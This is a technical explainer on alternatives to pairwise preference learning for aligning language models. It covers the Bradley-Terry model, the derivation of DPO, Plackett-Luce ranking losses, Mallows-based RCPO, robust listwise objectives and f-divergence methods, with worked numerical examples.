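# Alternatives to pairwise preference models in AI alignment: ranking models, IPO and KTO

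## Learning from pairwise comparisons: the Bradley-Terry model and DPO

Preference learning uses people's judgements of a language model's answers to train the model. A model that has only learned to continue text can give a helpful, rude or false reply to the same question. Developers usually shift it towards the replies people favour by using comparisons, in which a person, or another model standing in for one, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula, then converts these marks into scores.

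Several methods depart from this approach. Plackett-Luce ranking models learn from orderings of several answers, IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) uses a different scale for the strength of a preference, and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) learns from single answers labeled good or bad. All of them are easiest to understand as changes to DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which is based on the Bradley-Terry model and trains a language model directly on comparisons.

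Training needs a loss function, a quantity that training makes as small as possible, but nobody can write one down for what people want from an answer (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Preference data serve as a substitute. One reason to use comparisons is that people find it far easier to say which of two things they prefer than to give calibrated scores (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*).

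The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the standard process of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into four stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers; collecting preference data; fitting a reward model; and reinforcement learning against that reward model. The language model being trained is the policy, $\pi$, which assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the SFT model.

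### From choices to scores

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the formula in the late 1920s to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952, had food in mind. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his interest to taste tests, where no natural measuring scale exists and where the senses tire if a judge must try many samples at once. Each item gets a score, here the reward $r(x,y)$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the chance of choosing one item over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

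$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a preference probability of 50%, a reward difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Conversely, a preference probability $p$ corresponds to a reward difference of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the preference probabilities, and DPO uses this fact.

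The Bradley-Terry formula cannot fit every set of preferences. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways to derive it, and one of the simplest is to require that odds multiply along a chain. Suppose 60% of people choose A over B (odds of 1.5) and 60% choose B over C. The odds of A over C must then be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or about 69%. If only 50% of people actually choose A over C, no set of scores can fit all three percentages.

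In Bradley's experience, the model usually fitted data from food technology and consumer testing well, but one of his examples shows that pooling judges can hide their differences. Two judges compared pork roasts from hogs on three different diets. One judge chose the roast from diet 1 in one of ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven of ten. In the pooled data, diet 1 won eight of twenty comparisons and the three diets looked nearly equal, which described neither judge. Preferences about text can also be hard to capture in a single score. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists preferences that drift during labelling, that depend on framing, and that have several dimensions which a scalar reward reduces to one number.

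### The reward model and the limit on movement

A language model can give so many different answers that no table could hold a score for each, so a neural network computes the scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual construction: the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts this reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

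$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, here over the preference pairs in the dataset. A pair with equal rewards contributes 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 3 the contribution drops to 0.05, and if it trails by 3 the contribution is 3.05. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising this loss brings the fitted choice probabilities as close as possible to those in the data, with an exact match wherever some set of scores can reproduce them. If 60% of people choose A over B, the fitted reward difference is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41.

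High reward alone is a poor target for the policy. Developers fit the reward model on a limited set of answers, and its scores are unreliable for text unlike them; a policy free to chase the score may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

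The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The setting $\beta$ controls the penalty for moving away, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Developers usually maximise this objective with a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), which requires generating new answers throughout training.

On paper the maximum has an exact formula. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, goes through the algebra line by line. Put the KL term inside the average, divide by $-\beta$ so that the maximum becomes a minimum, and merge the two terms into one logarithm:

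$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{u(x,y)}\right], \qquad u(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

This looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it a proper probability distribution and leaves over a term $-\log Z(x)$ that the policy cannot affect. The remaining divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the policy equals that distribution. So the optimum is

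$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescales. $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible answer. For answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the sum has about $10^{470}$ terms.

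### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead of the policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The intractable sum is still there, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so both rewards carry the identical term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it:

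$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\,\big[s^*(y_w) - s^*(y_l)\big], \qquad s^*(y) = \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The constant cancels only if there are two answers to the same prompt. Feedback on a single answer leaves it in place, which is why KTO needs its own reference point.

The implicit reward of answer $y$, written $s^*(y)$, is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for $y$ to the reference policy's. Rafailov and colleagues include the factor beta in their definition, but keeping it separate makes the methods easier to compare. The bracket as a whole is the log-ratio gap, $h$, which is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. It is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, so a gap of 1 nat means that the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, since training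 began.

The last step is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$, in the place of the unknown optimum and reuse the reward model's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\, h_\theta)\big], \qquad h_\theta = s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)$$

where $s_\theta(y)$ is the implicit reward of answer $y$ with $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$.

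Computing this takes four log-probabilities per pair. There is no separate reward model, and the policy generates nothing during training. The gradient of the loss makes the effect of a training step visible:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down. The weight $\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)$ is one half at the start, when the policy and reference agree. It shrinks towards zero as the gap $h_\theta$ grows, and approaches 1 for pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests, a version without the weight could make the model's text degenerate.

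Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that DPO performed about as well as PPO or better. When GPT-4 compared summaries of Reddit posts with human-written references, it preferred DPO's summaries about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57% of the time. This lead is modest and comes from the inventors' own test, and DPO's simplicity probably contributed as much to its adoption as its performance did.

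The DPO loss, like the losses of several later methods, depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, measured relative to the reference model. It can therefore decrease even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. For example, if both answers start at 1% and the preferred one drops to 0.5% while the other drops to 0.009%, the gap grows to about 4 nats, and the freed probability goes to answers that nobody has compared. Lambert shows a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the gap widened while the preferred answers' log-probability could still drift down.

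### One prompt, two answers

These methods are easy to compare in a small example with one prompt and two possible answers, A and B. 60% of people prefer A, the reference policy gives each answer a probability of 50%, and beta is 0.1. Treating the share of people who prefer A as the preference probability follows *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which defines this probability over the random choice of whom to ask.

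With unlimited data, 60% of the labels favour A and 40% favour B. Writing $h$ for A's implicit reward minus B's, the average loss is

$$-0.6\,\log\sigma(\beta h) - 0.4\,\log\sigma(-\beta h)$$

Labels for A push the gap up with weight $1-\sigma(\beta h)$, and labels for B push it down with weight $\sigma(\beta h)$. The two forces balance when $0.6\,(1-\sigma(\beta h)) = 0.4\,\sigma(\beta h)$, that is, when $\sigma(\beta h) = 0.6$. Hence

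$$h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 10 \times 0.405 \approx 4.05$$

Since the reference policy gives both answers the same probability, this gap is also the log of the policy's odds for A over B. The odds are $e^{4.05}$, or about 58 to 1, so A gets about 98% of the probability the policy assigns to the two answers.

A narrow majority has turned into near-certainty, without any error in the optimisation. RLHF with a perfect reward model would finish in the same place, because the 98% comes from the objective that the two methods share. Beta does most of the work:

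| Beta | Log-ratio gap at the optimum (nats) | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 4.05 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 8.11 | 99.97% |

The policy matches the split in opinion only when beta is 1. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

The result also depends on the even starting point. At the optimum, the policy's log-odds for A over B equal the reference policy's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by beta. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* to show what a poor reference policy can do. If the reference policy gives A only 1%, its log-odds are −4.60. Adding 4.05 raises them to −0.54, so A ends at 37%, behind B, which most people like less. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy whenever the Bradley-Terry model holds, and here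 both finish at 37%. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the two stop being equivalent in such cases therefore goes too far for the optimum itself. But their practical warning stands, since a policy can minimize the DPO loss and still give the worse answer more often.

### Three restrictions

The set-up contains three separate restrictions, and a method can drop one without dropping the others.

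DPO in its usual form learns from pairs of answers. When an annotator ranks five answers, DPO has to treat the ranking as ten unrelated comparisons. Plackett-Luce models instead assign a probability to the whole ranking, treating it as a sequence of choices of the best remaining answer. They keep the Bradley-Terry reward scale.

The log-odds scale is also a restriction, because it maps the strength of a preference to a number with no upper limit. A 60% majority corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41, a 99% majority to 4.60, and a unanimous preference to an infinite difference. Preferences often appear unanimous because a pair with only one label in the dataset has an observed share of 100%, even if people in general disagree about it. IPO replaces the log-odds with the preference probability, which cannot exceed 1, but it still learns from pairs.

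Finally, DPO can't use a user's thumbs-up on a single reply until somebody supplies a worse reply to the same prompt. KTO doesn't need pairs. According to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), it requires only binary feedback, which labels each answer as desirable or undesirable.

Whether lifting a restriction improves a model is an empirical question, and several kinds of evidence bear on it. Mathematical analysis and small simulations can show where a loss has its optimum, but not whether a large network reaches it. Data on how people judge text can test a method's assumptions about the judges. Experiments by a method's proposers can show that it works somewhere, usually in a setting they chose. Independent comparisons with equal tuning come closest to isolating the effect of the loss. Use in a released model proves that a method is workable at scale, but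 it is weak evidence about whether another loss would have done better.

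## Theory of ranking models: Plackett-Luce and learning from K answers at once

A ranking of five answers contains ten pairwise comparisons, but these are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because anyone who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. The Plackett-Luce model avoids counting the same evidence twice.

### A ranking as a series of choices

In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed his choice axiom: the odds of choosing one item over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. If people pick tea twice as often as coffee, they should still do so when juice joins the menu. With only two options the axiom has no content, as *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* points out, and it starts to restrict behaviour when a third appears. It implies that every item has a positive value and that people choose items in proportion to their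 values. Writing the value of an answer as $e^{r(x,y)}$, the chance of choosing $y$ from a set $S$ is

$$P(y \mid S, x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y' \in S} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

For two answers this is the Bradley-Terry formula. To extend the axiom from choices to rankings, Luce added the postulate that people rank items by choosing the best, then the best of the rest, and so on. Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen, in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*, note that the axiom and the postulate together yield the Plackett-Luce family. The statistician Robin Plackett derived it differently. In *The Analysis of Permutations* (1975), he defined a system of distributions over the $r!$ orders of $r$ objects, with up to $r!-1$ parameters, enough to fit any pattern of rankings, and applied it to election votes. The Plackett-Luce model is the simplest stage of that system, with one score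 per item. For five answers it has four free score differences, while the full system has 119 parameters.

With the answers numbered from best to worst, the probability of a ranking is a product of choices from a shrinking set:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0. A comes first with probability $e^2/(e^2+e+1) = 0.665$. B then beats C with probability $e/(e+1) = 0.731$. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486.

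Multiplying the three Bradley-Terry probabilities instead gives 0.731 × 0.881 × 0.731 = 0.471. The difference looks small, but the products don't form a distribution over rankings:

| Order | Plackett-Luce | Product of pairwise probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.471 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.173 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.173 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.023 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.009 |
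| Cycles | 0 | 0.127 |

Three independent comparisons among answers A, B and C have eight possible outcomes, and two of them are cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so the products of the pairwise probabilities assign 12.7% of the total probability to outcomes that an annotator who ranks the answers cannot produce.

### The same model with random rewards

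An equivalent account treats each answer's reward as noisy. A reader forms an impression $u_i = r_i + \varepsilon_i$ of each answer and ranks the answers from highest impression to lowest. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a long right tail, the Plackett-Luce formula gives the exact probability of each ranking. Ma, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference*, credit this result to Yellott (1977).

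If $\varepsilon_i$ is Gumbel, then $e^{-u_i}$ behaves like the waiting time for a random event that occurs at a constant rate of $e^{r_i}$. The highest impression corresponds to the shortest wait, and the probability that answer $i$ has the shortest wait is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is Luce's formula. These waiting times are memoryless, so after the first event occurs, the remaining waits have the same distributions as they did at the start. Each later stage of the ranking is therefore also a Luce choice among the answers that remain.

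The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows a logistic distribution. So under Plackett-Luce, the chance that A ranks above B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, exactly as in Bradley-Terry, regardless of which other answers are on the list. In the table, for example, the three orders with A above B have probabilities 0.486, 0.179 and 0.066, which add up to 0.731, or $\sigma(1)$.

### The DPO form

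Rafailov and colleagues note in the DPO paper that their method extends to Plackett-Luce rankings, and Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, write out the loss. As with pairs, the reward contains the incomputable sum $Z(x)$:

$$e^{r(x,y)} = Z(x)^{\beta}\, e^{\beta s^*(y)}$$

where $s^*(y)$ is the implicit reward. At stage $i$ the factor $Z(x)^\beta$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator:

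$$\frac{Z(x)^\beta\, e^{\beta s^*(y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} Z(x)^\beta\, e^{\beta s^*(y_j)}} = \frac{e^{\beta s^*(y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{\beta s^*(y_j)}}$$

It cancels at every stage because all the answers reply to the same prompt. Replacing the optimal policy with the trainable one gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{\beta s_\theta(y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{\beta s_\theta(y_j)}}\right]$$

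For $K=2$ this is the DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the substitution loses no generality, because a policy's implicit reward can represent every reward function consistent with Plackett-Luce, up to a constant for each prompt.

Training on longer rankings does not make the optimal policy less concentrated on the top answer, either. If answers A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform over them, and beta is 0.1, the optimal log-ratio gap between A and B is 10 nats. A then gets 99.995% of the probability, although only 66.5% of people would rank it first. This concentration comes from the reward scale and beta, as it does in DPO with pairs.

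### Pairs, full rankings and top choices

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the best-known case of training on rankings. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the developers split every ranking into all its pairs. With the answers again numbered from best to worst, the reward-model loss is the average Bradley-Terry loss over those pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j)\big)\right]$$

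Developers can also use the full Plackett-Luce likelihood, or keep only its first stage and learn from the top choice. Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *STAIF*, learn from the top choice for instructions with many constraints. They generate one answer that meets every constraint and several that omit or violate some, and they do not rank the failures. The loss is then a single softmax, which they show is equivalent to InfoNCE, a standard loss in contrastive learning.

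When three ranked answers have equal scores at the start of training, the three losses change those scores differently. The all-pairs loss raises the best answer and lowers the worst by the same amount, leaving the middle one unchanged. The full likelihood raises the best answer with weight 0.67 and the middle one with 0.17, and lowers the worst with 0.83. The top-choice loss also raises the best answer with weight 0.67, but lowers the middle and worst answers equally, with weight 0.33 each.

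*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the all-pairs estimator with the full likelihood. The paper assumes that rankings follow Plackett-Luce and that the reward is a linear function of fixed features, which amounts to training only the last layer of a reward model. Both estimators then converge to the true reward, with an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of rankings. InstructGPT's all-pairs method is therefore sound, even though its product of pairwise probabilities is not a proper likelihood. With enough data, however, the full likelihood gives estimates with a smaller variance.

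For limited data, however, Zhu and colleagues' bound is worse for the full likelihood. It contains an extra factor that grows with $K$, which they think comes from loose analysis. Their simulation supports this view. They drew random three-dimensional features and rewards, generated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine answers, and fitted both estimators. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and the gap was larger with nine answers.

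The size of the gain matters more to a developer than its existence. It has a closed form in the simplest case, where every answer has its own score and all the true rewards are equal. The large-sample variance of a fitted reward difference is then proportional to $(K-1)/(K-H_K)$ for the full likelihood, with $H_K = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K$. It is proportional to $4(K+1)/(3K)$ for all pairs, to $K$ for the top choice alone, and to $2(K-1)$ for one random pair per prompt. Dividing by the first of these gives the number of prompts needed for equal accuracy:

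| Information used from each prompt | 4 answers | 9 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking likelihood | 1 | 1 |
| All pairs | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| Top choice only | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| One random pair | 3.8 | 12.3 |

Almost all the benefit comes from having the ranking. Switching from all pairs to the exact likelihood reduces the number of prompts needed by only 6% with four answers per prompt and about 12% with nine. Unequal rewards would change these figures. The table also leaves out the annotator's effort, and ordering nine answers takes more effort than naming the best. Zhu and colleagues restrict their analysis to short lists because people struggle to compare many items at once, and they cite one recommendation of at most seven.

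### Assumptions kept from Bradley-Terry

Plackett-Luce removes Bradley-Terry's restriction to pairs but keeps its other assumptions. Because the pairwise marginals of Plackett-Luce are Bradley-Terry, it can fit only the sets of pairwise percentages that Bradley-Terry can fit.

Luce's axiom, usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives, also becomes a real constraint. Near-duplicate answers are the classic problem. Suppose people split evenly between answers A and B, and a developer adds A′, a copy of A with one word changed. People who prefer A now divide their first choices between A and A′, so the shares should be 50% for B and 25% each for A and A′. Plackett-Luce cannot produce these shares if people are evenly split between each pair of answers. It gives each answer a third, so B's predicted share falls from a half to a third when the copy is added.

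In terms of random rewards, the problem is the assumption that the noise is independent. Someone who happens to like A will like A′ for the same reason, so the noise terms for A and A′ should be correlated. Decision Science News notes that Luce's axiom deliberately leaves out item similarity, because it was meant as a simple theory whose failures would show where it needed elaboration.

Near-duplicates matter for language models because several samples from one policy often resemble each other. They also break the agreement between the three losses. Assume that everyone ranks the two copies next to each other, in random order, and that half of the people put B above both and half put it below. With a uniform reference policy over the three answers and beta at 0.1, unlimited data lead to these results:

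| Loss | Fitted reward of B minus that of A | B's share in the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0 | 33% |
| Full ranking likelihood | −0.25 | 4% |
| Top choice only | +0.69 | 99.8% |

The all-pairs loss recovers the even split because every pair in these rankings is evenly split. Under the top-choice loss, the divided vote counts as evidence against A. The full likelihood errs in the other direction because when B comes last, it has lost two choices in a row, and the second loss counts as new evidence. Zhu and colleagues' proof that the full likelihood is more efficient than the all-pairs loss depends on the Plackett-Luce model being true, and here the all-pairs loss gives the better answer. Ma and colleagues, who build on the model themselves, say its independence assumption is sometimes too strong for real applications. Feedback data can help test whether people's rankings of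 text satisfy it.

Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, identifies the same restriction through medical statistics. The Plackett-Luce likelihood has the same form as the one used to fit the Cox model of survival times, in which the ratio between two patients' risks stays constant over time. In the race described above, this means the ratio between two answers' rates never changes. Nagpal concludes that the model will probably misestimate preferences on polarising topics, where people's views of an answer vary widely.

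For example, suppose half of the people rate a provocative answer 5 out of 5 and half rate it 1, while everyone rates a plain answer 3 and a poor answer 2. The provocative answer wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. The model can match those results only if all three rewards are equal, but everyone prefers the plain answer to the poor one. This problem arises only with three or more answers, because with two, a single reward difference can match any preference probability.

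Plackett-Luce also assumes that people rank from the best answer down, an assumption Bradley-Terry does not need. If people instead picked the worst answer first and worked upwards, with the analogous formula, the pairwise probabilities would be the same but the probabilities of full rankings would differ. For example, if answers A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the order A, C, B has a probability of 0.179 when people start with the best answer and 0.216 when they start with the worst.

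### Choice by rank: RCPO

Some ranking methods replace the Plackett-Luce formula. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) proposes Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), which takes a model of how people choose from a set, expresses its rewards through the policy, and maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices. RCPO works with any choice model that depends on the prompt and the set only through the rewards and has a likelihood that is easy to compute. Plackett-Luce meets both conditions. Tang and Feng's main alternative is a Mallows model, a type of ranking model that dates from 1957.

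A Mallows model assumes one central ranking of all possible answers. The probability of any other ranking falls exponentially with its distance from the centre, at a speed set by a dispersion $\phi$ between 0 and 1. Most distance measures require a sum over all permutations. Tang and Feng use one called the reverse major index, which gives a simple formula for choosing $y$ from a set $S$:

$$P(y \mid S, x) = \frac{\phi^{\,d(y,S)}}{1 + \phi + \dots + \phi^{|S|-1}}$$

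Here $d(y,S)$ is the number of answers in the set that the central ranking places above $y$. With $\phi = 0.5$, the better of two answers wins 67% of the time, no matter how much better it is. In a set of three, the answers win 57%, 29% and 14% of the time, from best to worst.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives fails under this formula. The odds of the best answer over the worst are 2 to 1 when only those two are compared, but 4 to 1 when an answer ranked between them is added. This change doesn't depend on how similar the answers are, so the formula doesn't solve the problem of near-duplicates. Suppose A ranks above B, and a copy of A, A′, is added and ranks just below A. B's share falls from 33% to 14%, although the copy's share should come from A.

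The loss for a top choice is $-\log\phi(x)$ times the number of answers in the set that the policy scores above the chosen one. A count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so Tang and Feng replace each jump with a logistic curve. For a pair the loss becomes

$$-\log\phi(x)\cdot\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)$$

where $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio gap. They estimate $-\log\phi(x)$ with a proxy based on entropy, and prompts on which preferences seem more concentrated receive more weight. When annotators rank the top $k$ answers, mistakes near the top cost more: in a set of five, reversing the first two carries a weight of 4 and reversing the second and third a weight of 3.

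Dropping the logarithm that DPO places around the logistic function changes which pairs drive training. Ignoring the common factor beta and the prompt weight, the strength of the push is:

| $\beta h_\theta$ | DPO | Mallows pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (policy strongly disagrees with the label) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 (policy strongly agrees) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy gets most wrong, while the Mallows loss gives them almost none. This helps when the label is wrong, but when the label is right, it leaves the policy's error largely uncorrected. Tang and Feng suggest that the method is robust to noisy feedback because it relies on order alone.

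The Mallows loss also ignores the size of a majority. In the two-answer example where 60% of people prefer A, the average loss is proportional to $0.6\,\sigma(-\beta h) + 0.4\,\sigma(\beta h)$. This falls from 0.5 at a gap of zero towards 0.4 as the gap grows and never reaches a minimum, so the loss favours an unlimited gap, as it does for any majority. DPO's loss has its minimum at a gap of 4.05 nats for a 60% majority. In practice, the gap under the Mallows loss stops growing only because the gradient becomes too small or training ends.

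### Ties and unreliable rankings

The Plackett-Luce formula gives no probability to a tie. For pairs, the random-reward account can be extended to include ties by assuming that people declare one whenever their two impressions differ by less than some threshold $\tau$. Answer 1 then wins with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2 - \tau)$, answer 2 wins with probability $\sigma(r_2 - r_1 - \tau)$, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With equal rewards and a threshold of 0.5, each answer wins 38% of the time and 24% of comparisons end in a tie. A developer can then use recorded ties as evidence that the rewards are close, instead of discarding them or breaking them at random.

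Ma and colleagues study data that place groups of items in order but leave the order within each group unknown, as five-star ratings do. The likelihood of such data is the sum of the probabilities of all full rankings that fit the groups. In the three-answer example, the probability that A and B both beat C is 0.486 + 0.216 = 0.702. Direct summation is infeasible for large groups, since 20 items have more than $10^{18}$ orders. Ma and colleagues use the Gumbel account to turn the sum into a series of one-dimensional integrals, and the computation time grows roughly with the cube of the group size. Their method treats equal ratings as missing information about a strict order, not as evidence that the items are equally good.

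Recorded rankings may also be wrong, because of careless annotators, near-ties or a faulty reward model that stands in for people. Wu and colleagues keep the Plackett-Luce likelihood and train against the worst errors within a limit. They let an imaginary adversary move a share $\rho$ of the probability from the recorded ranking to any other ranking of the same answers. The loss becomes

$$(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\text{recorded ranking}) + \rho\,\max_{\text{rankings}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}$$

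For nine answers, the maximum is taken over 362,880 rankings, but Wu and colleagues prove that sorting the answers from the lowest current score to the highest gives the worst one. The order affects only the denominators in the Plackett-Luce loss, and these are largest when the highest-scoring answers are ranked last. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the order A, B, C has a loss of 0.72 and the reverse order has a loss of 3.72. At $\rho = 0.1$, the robust loss for A, B, C is therefore 1.02.

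The correction keeps the policy closer to the reference. In the two-answer example, when 60% of labels favour A and $\rho$ is 0.1, the adversary in effect reduces the majority to 54%. At beta 0.1, the optimal gap drops from 4.05 to 1.60 nats, and the policy's probability of A from 98% to 83%. For majorities below about 56%, the optimal gap is zero, so the policy stays at the reference. Unanimous labels, which drive the DPO gap towards infinity, give a gap of 22 nats with the correction.

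Wu and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed dataset, the robust loss is convex if the policy's log-probabilities are linear in its parameters up to normalisation, so training can approach the global optimum. When the policy generates its own lists during training, they guarantee only an approximately stationary point. Both results rely on a version of the linear assumption that neural networks don't satisfy. The method protects against bad labels but still assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, because it keeps the Plackett-Luce likelihood.

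### Ranked f-divergence objectives

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) presents f-RPO, a method that does not use a probability formula for rankings. It sorts the ranked answers into two overlapping collections, one of answers in the role of the better alternative and one of answers in the role of the worse. Training then uses the implicit reward to tell the two collections apart. The loss depends on the choice of f-divergence, a family of measures of how far two distributions differ that includes the KL divergence.

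The procedure draws a rank $i$ for the better role, with a weight proportional to the number of answers below it, and then a lower rank $j$ for the worse role, with a weight proportional to the distance $j-i$. In a ranking of three, the top answer appears only in the better collection and the bottom answer only in the worse. The middle answer has weight 1/3 in the better collection and 2/9 in the worse. Writing $r_i = \beta s_\theta(y_i)$, $\rho(i)$ for the chance of drawing rank $i$ and $q(j \mid i)$ for the chance of then drawing $j$, the version based on the reverse KL divergence has the loss

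$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \rho(i)\Big(e^{-r_i} + \sum_{j=i+1}^{K} q(j \mid i)\, r_j\Big)\right]$$

Each answer's implicit reward $r$ enters the loss on its own, while DPO and Plackett-Luce use only the differences between rewards. The best value of $r$ for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its density in the better collection to its density in the worse one.

With two answers per prompt, the target for an answer that beats a share $F$ of the pool it was drawn from is $\log\frac{F}{1-F}$. An answer that beats 90% of the pool has a target of 2.20. The reward therefore measures an answer's standing in the pool, and would change if the developer drew the alternatives from a weaker model.

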